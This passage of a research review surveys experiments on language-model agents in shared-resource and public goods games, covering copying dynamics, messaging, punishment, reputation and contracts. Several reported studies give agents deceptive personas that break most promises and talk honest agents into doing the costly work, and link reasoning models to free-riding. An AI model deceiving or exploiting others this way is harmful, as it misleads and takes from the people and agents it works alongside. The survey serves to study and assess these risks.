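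In a lake where the fish stock regrew slowly, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer when they started as altruists, and the smaller models collapsed early whatever their beliefs. In a lake where the stock regrew quickly, the smaller models often lasted longer when they started selfish, because altruists sometimes caught too little to eat. DeepSeek-R1 often came close to the full 50 rounds there, especially from a selfish start, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o levelled off at about 30 rounds. The choice of model explained 28% of the variation in survival in that lake, and the mix of beliefs explained only 2%.

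Exploiters may still be harmful despite the small effect of composition. Agents could revise their beliefs during the game, so a group that started selfish might not have stayed selfish. A starving altruist also counts as a collapse when survival time is measured, even if the lake is full. Still, the result usefully corrects the written game, where more restraint never empties the stock. An agent that does not know how fast a resource regrows can take too little as well as too much.

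Gupta and colleagues then removed agents' ability to learn from successful peers, to vote, or both. Groups with neither ability lasted 16 rounds on average, groups that could only learn from peers lasted 18, and groups that could only vote lasted 27. Vote-only groups that started selfish lasted 38 rounds. The researchers suggest that learning from peers can make selfish groups less stable because agents may imitate whoever has recently caught the most, which is often the agent doing the most damage to the shared lake.

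## What happens when users copy the most successful agents

The researchers set the number of exploiters in each group in the self-play sweep, but with real assistants that number depends on users, who may switch to the model or copy the instructions of others they see doing better. Willis and colleagues simulate this with 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. Each user plays a strategy drawn at random from those the model wrote for that attitude. The strategies play in randomly formed groups of 4 or 64 until each has played four games. Users then compare payoffs, some switch, and a new generation begins. The population is the same for both group sizes, so any difference in results comes from group size.

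### Two rules for copying

In February, the users started out evenly split among six models and two attitudes. After each generation, the 64 users with the highest payoffs kept their model, attitude and strategy. Each of the other 448 copied the model and attitude of a user chosen with probability proportional to payoff, and drew a new strategy. Copiers also had a 10% chance of a random change, or mutation. A run ended when one combination of model and attitude reached 75% of the population, or after 200 generations. The most common combination at that point won.

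This rule favors defectors more strongly as cooperation declines. Suppose half the members of a large public goods group always contribute and the rest always defect. A contributor earns 1 a round and a defector earns 2, so users copy the defector twice as often. If only a tenth contribute, the payoffs are 0.2 and 1.2, so users copy the defector six times as often, although it still earns only 1 more.

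In May, a user compares itself with one other user and copies that user's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

The gap is the other user's payoff minus the user's own, rescaled to be at most 1, and β sets how strongly users react to it. Willis and colleagues mainly use β = 1, at which even the largest possible gap gives a copying probability of only 73%. A gap of 0.1 gives 52%. As in the Moran process, users sometimes copy someone who is doing worse. At β = 1, the user with the highest payoff would copy the user with the lowest 27% of the time. The mutation rate is also much lower than in February, at 0.25%, or about one user in 400.

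### Large groups end up selfish

In groups of 64, the population did not keep most of its cooperators, even though it reacts so weakly to payoffs. The table gives the welfare efficiency in the May version, with the score of a group in which nobody cooperates for comparison.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 | Groups of 64 if nobody cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 0% |
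| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 24% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 0% |

In the collective-risk game, the groups of 64 did slightly worse than if nobody had contributed. A few members still gave up their unit, but fewer than the 32 the group needed.

GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies gained most from the large groups. In a version of the simulation with 16 games per generation instead of four, they had 66% of the users in the public goods game and 79% in the collective-risk game. In the common-pool game they had 31%, behind Claude Haiku 4.5's selfish strategies with 36%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's selfish strategies can keep a public goods group going on their own, but they reached only 17% in that game.

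Players in the same public goods game receive the same share of the project, so their totals differ only by how often each contributed. A strategy that contributes early may rescue its group, but one that waits for others to contribute earns more in that group. Large groups formed at random all have nearly the same mix of strategies, so users in different groups receive similar shares too. Users who compare totals are therefore mostly comparing how little each strategy contributed.

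In the February results, group size also affected which strategies won in two of the three games. Claude Haiku 4.5's exploitative strategies won all 100 runs of the public goods game at both group sizes. With groups of 64, they also won all the collective-risk runs and 98 of the common-pool runs. With groups of four, they split the collective-risk runs equally with GPT-5 Mini's exploitative strategies. Collective strategies won only in the common-pool game with groups of four, where they took every run. Gemini 2.5 Flash's won 91, GPT-5 Mini's eight and DeepSeek R1's one.

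The word "won" can be misleading here because no run with groups of four reached the 75% mark in 200 generations. With groups of 64, every public goods run reached it, after 14 generations on average. Final efficiency in the three games was 20%, 52% and 73% with groups of four, and 12%, 20% and 5% with groups of 64. Because the February and May versions differ in so many ways, their agreement about large groups is better evidence than either result alone.

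### Does the strength of copying matter?

Willis and colleagues acknowledged in February that they had not tuned the simulation's settings or tested how much the results depended on them. In May they varied β and the number of games. Each cell below gives the welfare efficiency, then the share of users with a collective attitude. The middle column comes from the version with 16 games per generation, and the other two come from versions with four.

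| Game and group size | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 71%, 53% | 63%, 40% | 49%, 18% |
| Collective risk, 4 | 67%, 26% | 57%, 19% | 56%, 24% |
| Common pool, 4 | 83%, 61% | 90%, 54% | 94%, 12% |
| Public goods, 64 | 19%, 23% | 4%, 10% | 1%, 4% |
| Collective risk, 64 | 26%, 24% | 23%, 9% | 24%, 3% |
| Common pool, 64 | 24%, 36% | 14%, 20% | 8%, 6% |

At β = 0.25, the largest possible gap gives a copying probability of only 56%. In the public goods game with groups of four, copying at that strength hardly favored any of the six combinations of model and attitude. Each had between 12% and 18% of the users, compared with 17% if the shares were equal. In groups of 64, the same strength still gave GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies 42% of the users and reduced efficiency to 19%.

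In the common-pool game with groups of four, by contrast, efficiency rose from 83% to 94% as copying became stronger, even though the collective share fell from 61% to 12%. An efficiency of 94% is about what a group earns if everybody always holds back. At β = 4, 87% of the users had Gemini's selfish strategies, whose groups of four do well in this game without any collective members. A population can therefore come to consist almost entirely of strategies labelled selfish without losing efficiency, if the ones that spread cooperate when doing so raises their own payoff. In the public goods game with groups of four, however, strong copying reduced efficiency to 49%.

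### Why small groups do better

Willis and colleagues explained the February success of collective strategies in small groups partly by group selection. A small group is more likely to contain only collective strategies. Such a group does much better than the others, so users copy its members and collective strategies spread. The first step is certainly right, because if half the users are collective, a group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of being all collective, while a group of 64 has almost none.

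The argument leaves out mixed groups. In a public goods game where every agent either always contributes or always defects, a contributor and a defector can expect the same number of contributors among the other members, because groups form at random. The contributor therefore expects to earn 1 − 2/*n* less per round, exactly what it could gain by switching to defection. This holds however common contributors are and however much the groups differ. Members of an all-contributor group of four earn 2 each, but a single defector among three contributors earns 2.5, so the highest-earning users are in mixed groups.

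The check with 16 games also counts against the explanation. Willis and colleagues point out that playing many games averages away the variation between groups that group selection acts on. If cooperation in small groups depended on some users being lucky with their partners, playing four times as many games should have reduced it, but efficiency changed by at most two points in any game at either group size.

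So either the other players or the resource has to respond to a cooperator. The next table shows how much an agent in a group of four gains over 20 rounds by being collective instead of selfish. In the public goods column, each agent uses one of GPT-5.4 Mini's two typical strategies. In the common-pool column, each agent either always holds back or always takes the larger share, so only the resource responds.

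| Collective agents among the other three | Public goods | Common pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| 1 | +16.5 | +0.1 |
| 2 | −1.5 | +10.6 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −6.1 |

In both games, an agent does better by being collective when its group is one cooperator short of the number it needs. When everyone else in the group is collective, an agent does better by being selfish, which suggests that all-collective groups are not the source of the advantage. Groups still need to vary, because otherwise few agents would be in a group that is one cooperator short. If "group selection" means only that this variation is necessary, Willis and colleagues are right, but the groups that matter are the ones near the threshold.

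By these figures, when half the population is collective, a collective agent in the public goods game earns 5.4 units more on average than an exploitative one. Copying would then raise the collective share to about 82%. In the common-pool game, collective agents earn more on average when they make up about 14% to 84% of the population, even though they never respond to other agents. That may be why this was the only game that collective strategies won in February.

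In groups of 64 with the same pair of GPT strategies, a collective agent never leads by even a tenth of a unit on average, whatever share of the population is collective. When half the population is collective, exactly 31 of the other 63 members are collective only 10% of the time, and a collective agent ends up 0.25 behind on average. In the common-pool game, if one agent holds back, the stock yields at most about a tenth more over 20 rounds, while taking the larger share doubles the agent's portion.

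The simulated populations follow these examples only loosely. In the public goods game with groups of four, strong copying left only 18% of the users collective, far below 82%. One likely reason is that many of Gemini's selfish strategies contribute from the start. With such members in a group, a collective agent's contribution is less often decisive, and the agent still contributes in more rounds than they do, which lowers its payoff.

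### Copying whole groups

Group selection in a stricter sense means that whole groups compete and the better ones multiply. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, cite an experiment in which prompts that evolved under individual selection collapsed into defection, while group selection kept them prosocial. (In their own simulations of a collective-risk game, copying within a single group favored the model that contributed least.)

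The public goods payoffs suggest why it matters so much whether users copy individuals or whole groups. A group of *n* agents with *k* contributors earns an average of 1 + *k*/*n* per member, so each contributor raises the average by 1/*n*. If users copied whole groups according to this average, contributors would have an advantage at every group size, whereas they always have a disadvantage when users copy individuals. The advantage would be 0.25 in a group of four but only 0.016 in a group of 64, so users in large groups would have to react much more strongly to small differences. The 512 simulated users compare only individual payoffs, but something like group copying could happen if an organisation chose one assistant for all its staff and compared itself with other organisations.

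### Generations that write new strategies

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, also let successful agents influence later ones, but in their study the model writes new strategies in every generation. They used the donor game, in which one player can give up some of its resources so that another receives a larger amount. According to Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, the study ran for ten generations, and the more successful half of the agents survived each one. New agents wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5 and fell with GPT-4o.

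Selection by payoff therefore does not always lead to defection. But the result is hard to compare with the 512 users, because the donor game has two players at a time and lets a player's reputation affect what it receives. Vallinder and Hughes also note that they cannot rule out another cause, a bias in how the models rewrite strategies. If Claude tends to make any strategy a little more generous when passing it on, cooperation will rise over ten generations even if generous agents are no more successful.

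Pilgrim and colleagues show how large such a bias might be. They gave arithmetic problems to populations of 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different system prompts, and replaced bankrupt agents with rewritten copies of profitable ones. When wrong answers cost money, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a neutral condition, where they removed and copied agents at random, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. This second rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but it is large enough that one should not credit selection with every change in such a population. Willis and colleagues avoid the problem because copying a user only means drawing from a fixed set of strategies, but this also means that their models never improve a strategy after it fails.

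Pilgrim and colleagues ran a second market that charged agents for every token of output. Accuracy fell to 10%, although wrong answers were not penalized. Agents that gave short answers survived, and short answers were less accurate. The agents had no information about the payment rule and received no feedback, so they could not have planned this. Users who copy an assistant because it earns more could likewise copy other traits without meaning to.

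### Exploiters that keep cooperation going

In all these simulations, the worst case is a population of exploiters that never start cooperating. In *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026) studied a milder kind of exploiter. About a tenth of people in public goods experiments match others' contributions up to roughly half of the maximum, then contribute less as others contribute more. Otsubo and colleagues call this the hump-shaped strategy, and simulated how it competes with unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and conditional cooperators. The population of 250 groups began with only defectors and evolved for 50,000 generations, with more successful strategies leaving more offspring.

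The outcome depended on group size. These are the results for a project whose return rises steeply once average contributions pass one half:

| Group size | Most common strategy | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Conditional cooperation, 96% | High |
| 12 | Hump-shaped, 56% | 56% |
| 16 | Unconditional defection, 49% | 5% |

In groups of 12, unconditional cooperators also survived, making up 23% of the population. When Otsubo and colleagues removed the hump-shaped strategy, defectors took over in all groups of nine or more. The exploitative strategy had therefore sustained cooperation in groups of intermediate size. It slightly reduced cooperation in groups of four, where conditional cooperators did well without it.

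The decisive member again explains the result. If the project produces a return only when average contributions exceed one half, a group of hump-shaped players always stops just short of that threshold. Adding one unconditional cooperator pushes the group over it, so the cooperator earns back more than it gives and its strategy spreads. Among pure defectors, a single cooperator has no effect, because about half the group must already cooperate before one more can raise contributions above the threshold. The mixture of hump-shaped players and cooperators also keeps defectors out, because a defector who joins earns less than the players already there.

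So an assistant that contributes until a shared project is nearly safe, and then leaves the rest to others, could be good for a group even if its owner asked for selfish behavior. But these strategies come from experiments with people, not from language models. GPT-5.4 Mini's typical selfish strategy in the public goods game is almost the opposite, since it contributes only once half its opponents do. Otsubo and colleagues also simulated groups of at most 16, and cooperation had already collapsed at that size with the steep project in the table.

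### What the imitation model leaves out

The simulated users know what others earn and can switch agents freely. Willis and colleagues say their simulation omits brand loyalty and switching costs, among other factors. They treat the results as signs of risk and of differences between models, not as precise predictions.

Loyalty that makes users slower to react would probably delay the decline in large groups without preventing it, since efficiency was low there even at β = 0.25. A moderate one-time fee for switching, or the trouble of setting up a new assistant, could do more. In a group of 64 where GPT-5.4 Mini's typical pair cooperates successfully, a collective user would gain only about 2.9 units over 20 rounds by turning selfish, or 7 to 8% of what the user earns, and such a barrier could outweigh that. If the alternative were a strategy that always defects, the gain would be about 19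 units, or roughly half of the user's earnings, and few barriers would be large enough to outweigh it. Users' reluctance to switch therefore gives less protection when the available strategies are more exploitative.

Forming groups at random is another simplification, and it works against cooperators. Suppose a fixed share of each user's partners always has the same strategy as the user, perhaps because an employer installed the same assistant for everyone, and the rest are chosen at random. In the public goods game, unconditional contributors would then earn more than defectors if this share exceeded a third in groups of four, or 49% in groups of 64.

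## Whether communication, punishment or reputation protects a group

The agents in Willis and colleagues' games cannot talk to one another, identify free riders or fine them. Other researchers have given language models these abilities, mostly in groups of two to eight. The results depend heavily on whether agents can act against one exploiter without hurting everyone else.

### Messages between two players

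Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, tested messages in live play with Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google. Each agent has one of three personas. A neutral agent maximises its own payoff. A benevolent agent cares about the other player's payoff as much as its own and does not deceive, but it defends itself against exploitation. A deceptive agent puts itself first and may mislead others. Each game lasts 30 rounds, but the agents don't know this, and each move has a 10% chance of being reversed. When messages are allowed, each agent writes one sentence after choosing its move, and the others read it before the next round.

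In the prisoner's dilemma, messages helped honest agents recover from accidents. After both players had defected, neutral agents returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages and 9% without. An honest agent can announce that it will cooperate again, and its partner has good reason to believe it. Benevolent agents never broke a promise to cooperate, neutral agents broke about 1% of their promises, and deceptive agents broke 84%.

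Tirapongprasert and colleagues then simulated a population in which a persona spreads if it earns more than the average. They had only 15 games per pairing, so they resampled the results 2,000 times to see how much the outcome depended on chance. Without messages, an all-neutral population was stable in 86% of the resampled payoff tables and an all-deceptive one in 26% (a table can have more than one stable outcome). With messages, an all-benevolent population was stable in 70% of the tables, and the deceptive persona died out.

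That sounds better for the group than it is. These are the average payoffs per round that the researchers print, apparently from the games with messages:

| Persona | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Benevolent agents earn the most against every type, so they spread. But when paired with their own type, they earn only 1.90, while neutral agents earn 2.33. If a population went from all neutral to all benevolent, its welfare efficiency would fall from about 67% to 45%. Messages kept deceivers from spreading here, but the benevolent agents that replaced them cooperated in only a third of rounds, and their play most resembled a harsh version of tit for tat.

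### Messages in a group that shares its gains

The same researchers' public goods game has four agents who share a supply of apples. In each round, an agent either harvests or cleans up pollution. Harvesters divide the apples equally and cleaners get none. Pollution grows by 8 units a round and each cleaner removes 4, so two cleaners are enough to hold it steady. If it builds up, there are fewer apples for everyone. The table gives payoffs per round:

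| Group | Messages | Lone agent | Each of the other three | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 deceptive, 3 benevolent | No | 3.76 | 2.14 | 10.18 |
| 1 deceptive, 3 benevolent | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 | 11.27 |
| 1 neutral, 3 benevolent | No | 4.03 | 1.72 | 9.19 |
| 1 neutral, 3 benevolent | Yes | 1.50 | 2.39 | 8.67 |
| 1 benevolent, 3 deceptive | No | 1.86 | 2.64 | 9.78 |
| 1 benevolent, 3 deceptive | Yes | 0.79 | 3.32 | 10.75 |

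With messages, the lone deceiver earned almost twice as much, and each benevolent agent lost more than a third of its income. The group's total still rose by 11%, so a developer who looked only at the total would think the messages had helped. When deceivers were the majority, the total also rose, while the one benevolent agent lost more than half its income.

Both can happen because the honest agents cleaned more with messages. Without messages, the three honest agents in groups with one deceiver each cleaned in 62–63% of rounds, an average of slightly less than the two cleaners the group needs. With messages, they each cleaned in 71–78% of rounds, an average of 2.1 to 2.3 cleaners. As a result, there were more apples and fewer honest agents harvesting them. In 43% of the rounds in which it harvested, the deceiver encouraged the others to clean by promising to clean too.

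Messages lowered the payoff of a neutral agent, which also acts in its own interest but hardly ever lies. Among three benevolent agents, its payoff fell from 4.03 without messages to 1.50 with them. So in this game messages helped the dishonest exploiter, but not selfish agents in general.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute the difference between the two games to whether a cooperator can withhold the benefit from a particular agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that catches its partner lying can defect, and only the liar suffers. In the apple game, an agent that stops cleaning leaves more pollution for everyone, including itself. The prompt listed each agent's actions in recent rounds, so the others could see that the deceiver was harvesting, but they could not keep it away from the apples.

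I think the explanation is probably right, but comparing these two games supports it only weakly, because they also differ in group size and in whether a message goes to one partner or to everyone. A version in which agents could exclude someone from the harvest would test it directly. The experiment in *Think global, act local* comes closer to such a test, because people could withhold cooperation from particular neighbours.

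Messages help more when agents would cooperate if they expected the others to. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four different models play a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is each player's best choice if everyone else cooperates. Letting each agent send one word raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. In the public goods game, an announcement might also start cooperation among copies of GPT-5.4 Mini's typical selfish strategy, which wait for others to contribute first. But each copy would still gain by announcing a contribution and not making it.

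Madmoun and Lahlou report that messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% in a public goods game where agents could also punish one another, but the average payoff fell from 184 to 128 tokens. Every contribution adds to the group's total under their multiplier of 1.6, so punishment must have removed more tokens than the extra contributions added. With a multiplier of 4, messages led everyone to contribute and payoffs rose. But the game had four players, so each agent got its own contribution back in full and faced no dilemma.

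### Paying to punish

Punishment often helps people cooperate. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) cites experiments in which people sustained cooperation by fining each other and chose to move to groups that had sanctions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also let language models choose whether to join a group with sanctions.

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, studied punishment when exploiters are a minority. Eight agents running on Llama 3 70B eat in two groups of four and split each bill equally, so ordering the expensive meal passes most of its cost to the others. Two or three start as "reluctant cooperators", who order the expensive meal until someone punishes them and cooperate from then on. Four or five start as punishers, including some "moralists", who also punish anyone who fails to punish.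 After each meal, agents may copy the strategy of an agent that is doing better.

The reluctant cooperators took over when the prompt did not say how much punishment cost, in one case by the second meal, and disappeared when a punished agent lost three or six times what the punisher paid. These results are preliminary, because there were only six simulations of ten meals each, one for every combination of starting mix and cost. The exploiters were also unusually easy to deal with, because a single punishment reformed them permanently.

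More stubborn exploiters would make punishment expensive. In the usual model, which *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) adopts, a punisher pays separately for every defector it fines. Suppose a group of 64 plays the doubling project, and taking one unit from another player costs 0.3 units. The cooperators then have to fine each exploiter about 0.97 a round to remove the gain from defecting. If they share this cost equally, each cooperator pays:

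| Exploiters in the group | Each cooperator gets from the project | Each cooperator pays for fines |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 64 | 1.50 | 0.10 |
| 32 of 64 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 48 of 64 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

The cost of fining exploiters depends on how many there are for each cooperator, and hardly at all on the size of the group. Even a cost of 0.87 is worth paying if the exploiters start cooperating after one round, because everyone then earns 2. If they don't, the cooperators lose more every round than they get from the project. Each cooperator would also rather leave the fining to others, which economists call the second-order free-rider problem. Moralists are one solution because they also punish cooperators who don't fine exploiters, but they have to pay for that punishment too.

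*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of three cooperators and three free-riders. Each side follows a "constitution", a ranked list of rules in plain English. The cooperators' initial rules include contributing at least 60% of their wallet and punishing anyone who gives less than 10% for two rounds. The free-riders' initial rules include contributing at most 15% and announcing more than they give. The game lasts 20 rounds with a multiplier of 1.5, and it costs an agent 0.3 to take 1 from another. In each of 30 generations, a language model rewrites the cooperators' rules and then the free-riders' rules, and a search procedure favors versions that score well against the other side.

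The cooperators' score rose from 0.37 to 0.78 and the free-riders' from 0.18 to 0.78. Runs with multipliers of 1.2, 2 and 3 ended at about the same level. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the free-riders had to learn to contribute in order to avoid punishment, and the cooperators had to learn to punish in order to keep contributions high.

The way they score each side makes this conclusion doubtful. Agents cannot die in this game, so the formula reduces to

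score = 0.3 + 0.5 × (use of the common pool) − 0.2 × (free-riding within the side)

The formula rewards use of the pool and penalizes free-riding, but does not include what a side earns. The search would therefore push the free-riders towards contributing even if nobody could punish them, and there was no run without punishment to compare with. The result shows that a model can rewrite exploitative rules into cooperative ones when the score rewards cooperation, but it is little evidence that punishment made the exploiters cooperate.

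In another run, the free-riders' only aim was to lower the cooperators' score. They started with rules to contribute nothing and punish only cooperators. The cooperators' score stayed at about 0.20 through all 21 generations that produced working rules, and they never found a defence. (Some of the free-riders' scores in this run are above 0.8, the maximum under the published formula, so that formula may not be exactly the one used.) Exploiters can therefore benefit from punishment as well as cooperators can, and a group with a majority of exploiters has more agents who might use it against cooperators.

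Language models may not choose this kind of punishment if they write the rules themselves. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed and proposed rules for their own group in 30 runs across three environments. They proposed penalties for the simulation or an overseer to impose, but never proposed that an agent should give up part of its own payoff to punish another. This may be the more sensible choice in a large group, because individual cooperators then gain nothing by leaving punishment to others.

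### Reputation, mediators and contracts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to sustain cooperation in the same games. The researchers used six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and told every agent to maximise its own points. The groups therefore had no collective agents, although this instruction is milder than one to exploit others. The researchers did not include messages as a separate mechanism because defecting remains the best move in a single round whatever the players have said.

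With repetition, the same agents meet again and remember the last three rounds. With reputation, agents meet new partners each round and see those partners' records. A mediator is a program that plays on behalf of everyone who delegates to it, under rules that all the agents know in advance. For instance, it can cooperate only if everybody delegates. A contract makes agents pay one another depending on their moves. Each agent proposes a design for the mediator or contract, and the group votes on which one to use.

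The table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the agents achieved, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The public goods game has three players and a multiplier of 1.5.

| Mechanism | Public goods game | Average of four games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 7% |
| Repetition | 33% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 17% | 32% |
| Reputation, with records of earlier partners too | 10% | 23% |
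| Mediator | 47% | 70% |
| Contract | 88% | 80% |

Contracts work well because they change which move benefits a selfish agent most. Contributing in this game earns an agent half a unit less than defecting. If the contract makes each defector pay the others more than half a unit in total, contributing becomes the better move whatever the others do. In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts the models proposed made contributing at least as good as defecting in every case.

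A contract can still be unfair. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected. The small model Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Both averages varied a lot over three repetitions. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

Reputation helped much more in some games than in others. Agents with only their partner's record achieved 41% of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma and 67% in a game about trusting a business partner, but 17% in the public goods game. This fits the idea that a bad record is most useful when an agent can refuse to help that one partner. That cannot be the whole explanation, because agents achieved only 4% in a game about two sellers undercutting each other's prices.

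The researchers also simulated users switching to the models that earned more. In the public goods game, this raised cooperation to nearly 100% with repetition, mediators and contracts. In Willis and colleagues' groups of 64, copying successful users almost eliminated cooperation. The public goods game had groups of three, where each player's move matters far more to the others, and this probably explains much of the difference for repetition.

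Reputation can work better if agents talk about one another. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, used a version of the donor game in which the person who receives help, or is refused it, posts a public comment on the donor. No pair meets twice, so an agent can only benefit from helping if others hear about it. In theory, self-interested agents can sustain cooperation if

*γ* ≥ *c*/*b*

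where *c* is the cost of helping, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *γ* is how much an agent values a payoff in the next round compared with one now. Four reasoning models never cooperated without the comments. With them, they cooperated 69% to 100% of the time. When the game had a known end, reasoning models mostly defected even with comments, as standard theory predicts.

Zhu and colleagues then added a few exploiters. Agents helped a constant defector less the more they dealt with it. With most of the models, two liars who praised each other and slandered everyone else earned less than the honest agents. The exploiters were a minority in both tests. If liars wrote most of the comments, an honest newcomer would have much less reliable information.

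### What could work among hundreds of strangers

Messages would do little to protect the assistants that share an API. A selfish assistant can promise to send fewer requests without giving anything up, then break the promise, and nobody can tell which assistant broke it.

Publishing a record for each account would help only if someone could act on it without slowing the service for everyone else. Records kept by different observers would also have to agree. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites a 2018 analysis by Hilbe and colleagues, which found that well-known reputation rules can fail when observers have private, noisy or incomplete information, because the observers come to disagree about who is good. Disagreements would be hard to avoid if every assistant kept its own record of 255 others.

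Mediators and contracts that need everyone's consent have a different problem, because full agreement becomes less likely as the group grows. If each agent independently has a 99% chance of accepting, a group of three reaches full agreement 97% of the time and a group of 256 only 8% of the time. Requiring fewer agents to consent would make agreement easier, but a selfish agent could then stay out and still benefit.

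The API's operator can avoid both problems by making the terms a condition of access. In the doubling project with 256 players, a player gains 0.99 by keeping a unit instead of contributing it, so a charge of 1 for every unit kept makes contributing the better choice, however many of the others are exploiters. If the operator shares the proceeds equally among all the players, the group loses nothing overall, unlike with fines that cooperators have to pay to impose. For the API, the operator could charge for requests above a fair share. It could do this without knowing who the users are, because it only needs the number of requests each account sends, which it already has to count to enforce a rate limit.

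None of these studies tested such a charge in a group of hundreds, but the success of the binding ceiling in Ozono and colleagues' experiment with people supports the idea. The rules given to the models would also have to include the charge. Otherwise the models might write strategies that don't account for it, as they largely did when the multiplier changed. An exploiter could spread its requests over many accounts, so the operator would have to make extra accounts expensive or hard to open.

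## Whether newer and reasoning models make worse groups

In February, Willis and colleagues reported that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first. The May version of their paper drops this claim and compares only three recent models, so the evidence for a general trend is still limited to the six models from February.

### What six models can show

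The best evidence that newer and reasoning models make worse groups comes from the common-pool game. When few strategies were collective, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, the two oldest models, did better than Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini. But age is not the only difference, because neither of the two oldest models is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers.

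| Model | First released | Weights | Can reason before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | open | no |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | open | no |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | open | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | spring 2025 | closed | yes |
| GPT-5 Mini | August 2025 | closed | yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | closed | yes |

Age, reasoning, openness, the maker's training methods or luck could each explain the common-pool result. If the order of those five models were random, the two oldest would take the top two places one time in ten. The public goods game doesn't fit a simple trend, because the best exploitative groups there came from DeepSeek R1, a newer reasoning model.

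Mistral's result may also come from a failure to follow the prompt, since its exploitative and collective strategies were nearly the same. If a model ignored the attitude it was given and wrote strategies that hold back 70% of the time, its large groups would score about 50% in the common-pool game whatever their mix. A model that always takes the larger share when told to exploit, and always holds back when told to serve the group, would score 0% with all-exploitative groups and 95% with all-collective ones. Comparing only the exploitative groups would therefore make the model that ignores its instructions seem safer. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best all-collective groups in this game, so its poor exploitative groups may partly reflect how closely it follows instructions.

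Willis and colleagues also dropped strategies that Llama and Mistral could not turn into working code. The remaining strategies were probably simpler than the full set, which could have made those models' groups look better or worse.

Comparing successive models from the same maker removes some of these differences. In the public goods game, the Gemini and GPT models from May needed fewer collective strategies to do well than their predecessors from February. This is only weak evidence against the claim that newer models make worse groups, because the prompts and attitude words also changed.

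### Reasoning and free-riding

Reasoning is a more plausible cause than age, because several experiments in live play link reasoning to free-riding. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven agents using the same model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and joins one of two groups. The game multiplies each group's contributions by 1.6 and divides them equally among its members. In one group, members can also spend tokens from a second allowance of 20 to reward or punish each other. Each token spent either gives another member 1 or takes away 3. Agents' labels change every round, so nobody can build a reputation. An agent earns 52 a round if everyone contributes everything and 40 if nobody contributes.

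| Model | Average contribution | Contributions of 5 or less | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
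| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The top four models, none of which reason before answering, all contributed more than any reasoning model. But o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, the opposite of what one would expect if reasoning itself caused free-riding. At high effort it also earned the least of all. Given its contributions, each agent would have earned about 47.5 tokens a round without punishment, so punishment must have destroyed more than 10 of those tokens. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run.

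Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models from the same maker with and without reasoning. Their public goods game is the doubling project with four players and a single round. These are the shares of 100 trials in which the model contributed:

| Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 96% | o1: 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 2% |
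| DeepSeek-V3: 23% | DeepSeek-R1: 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking: 93% |

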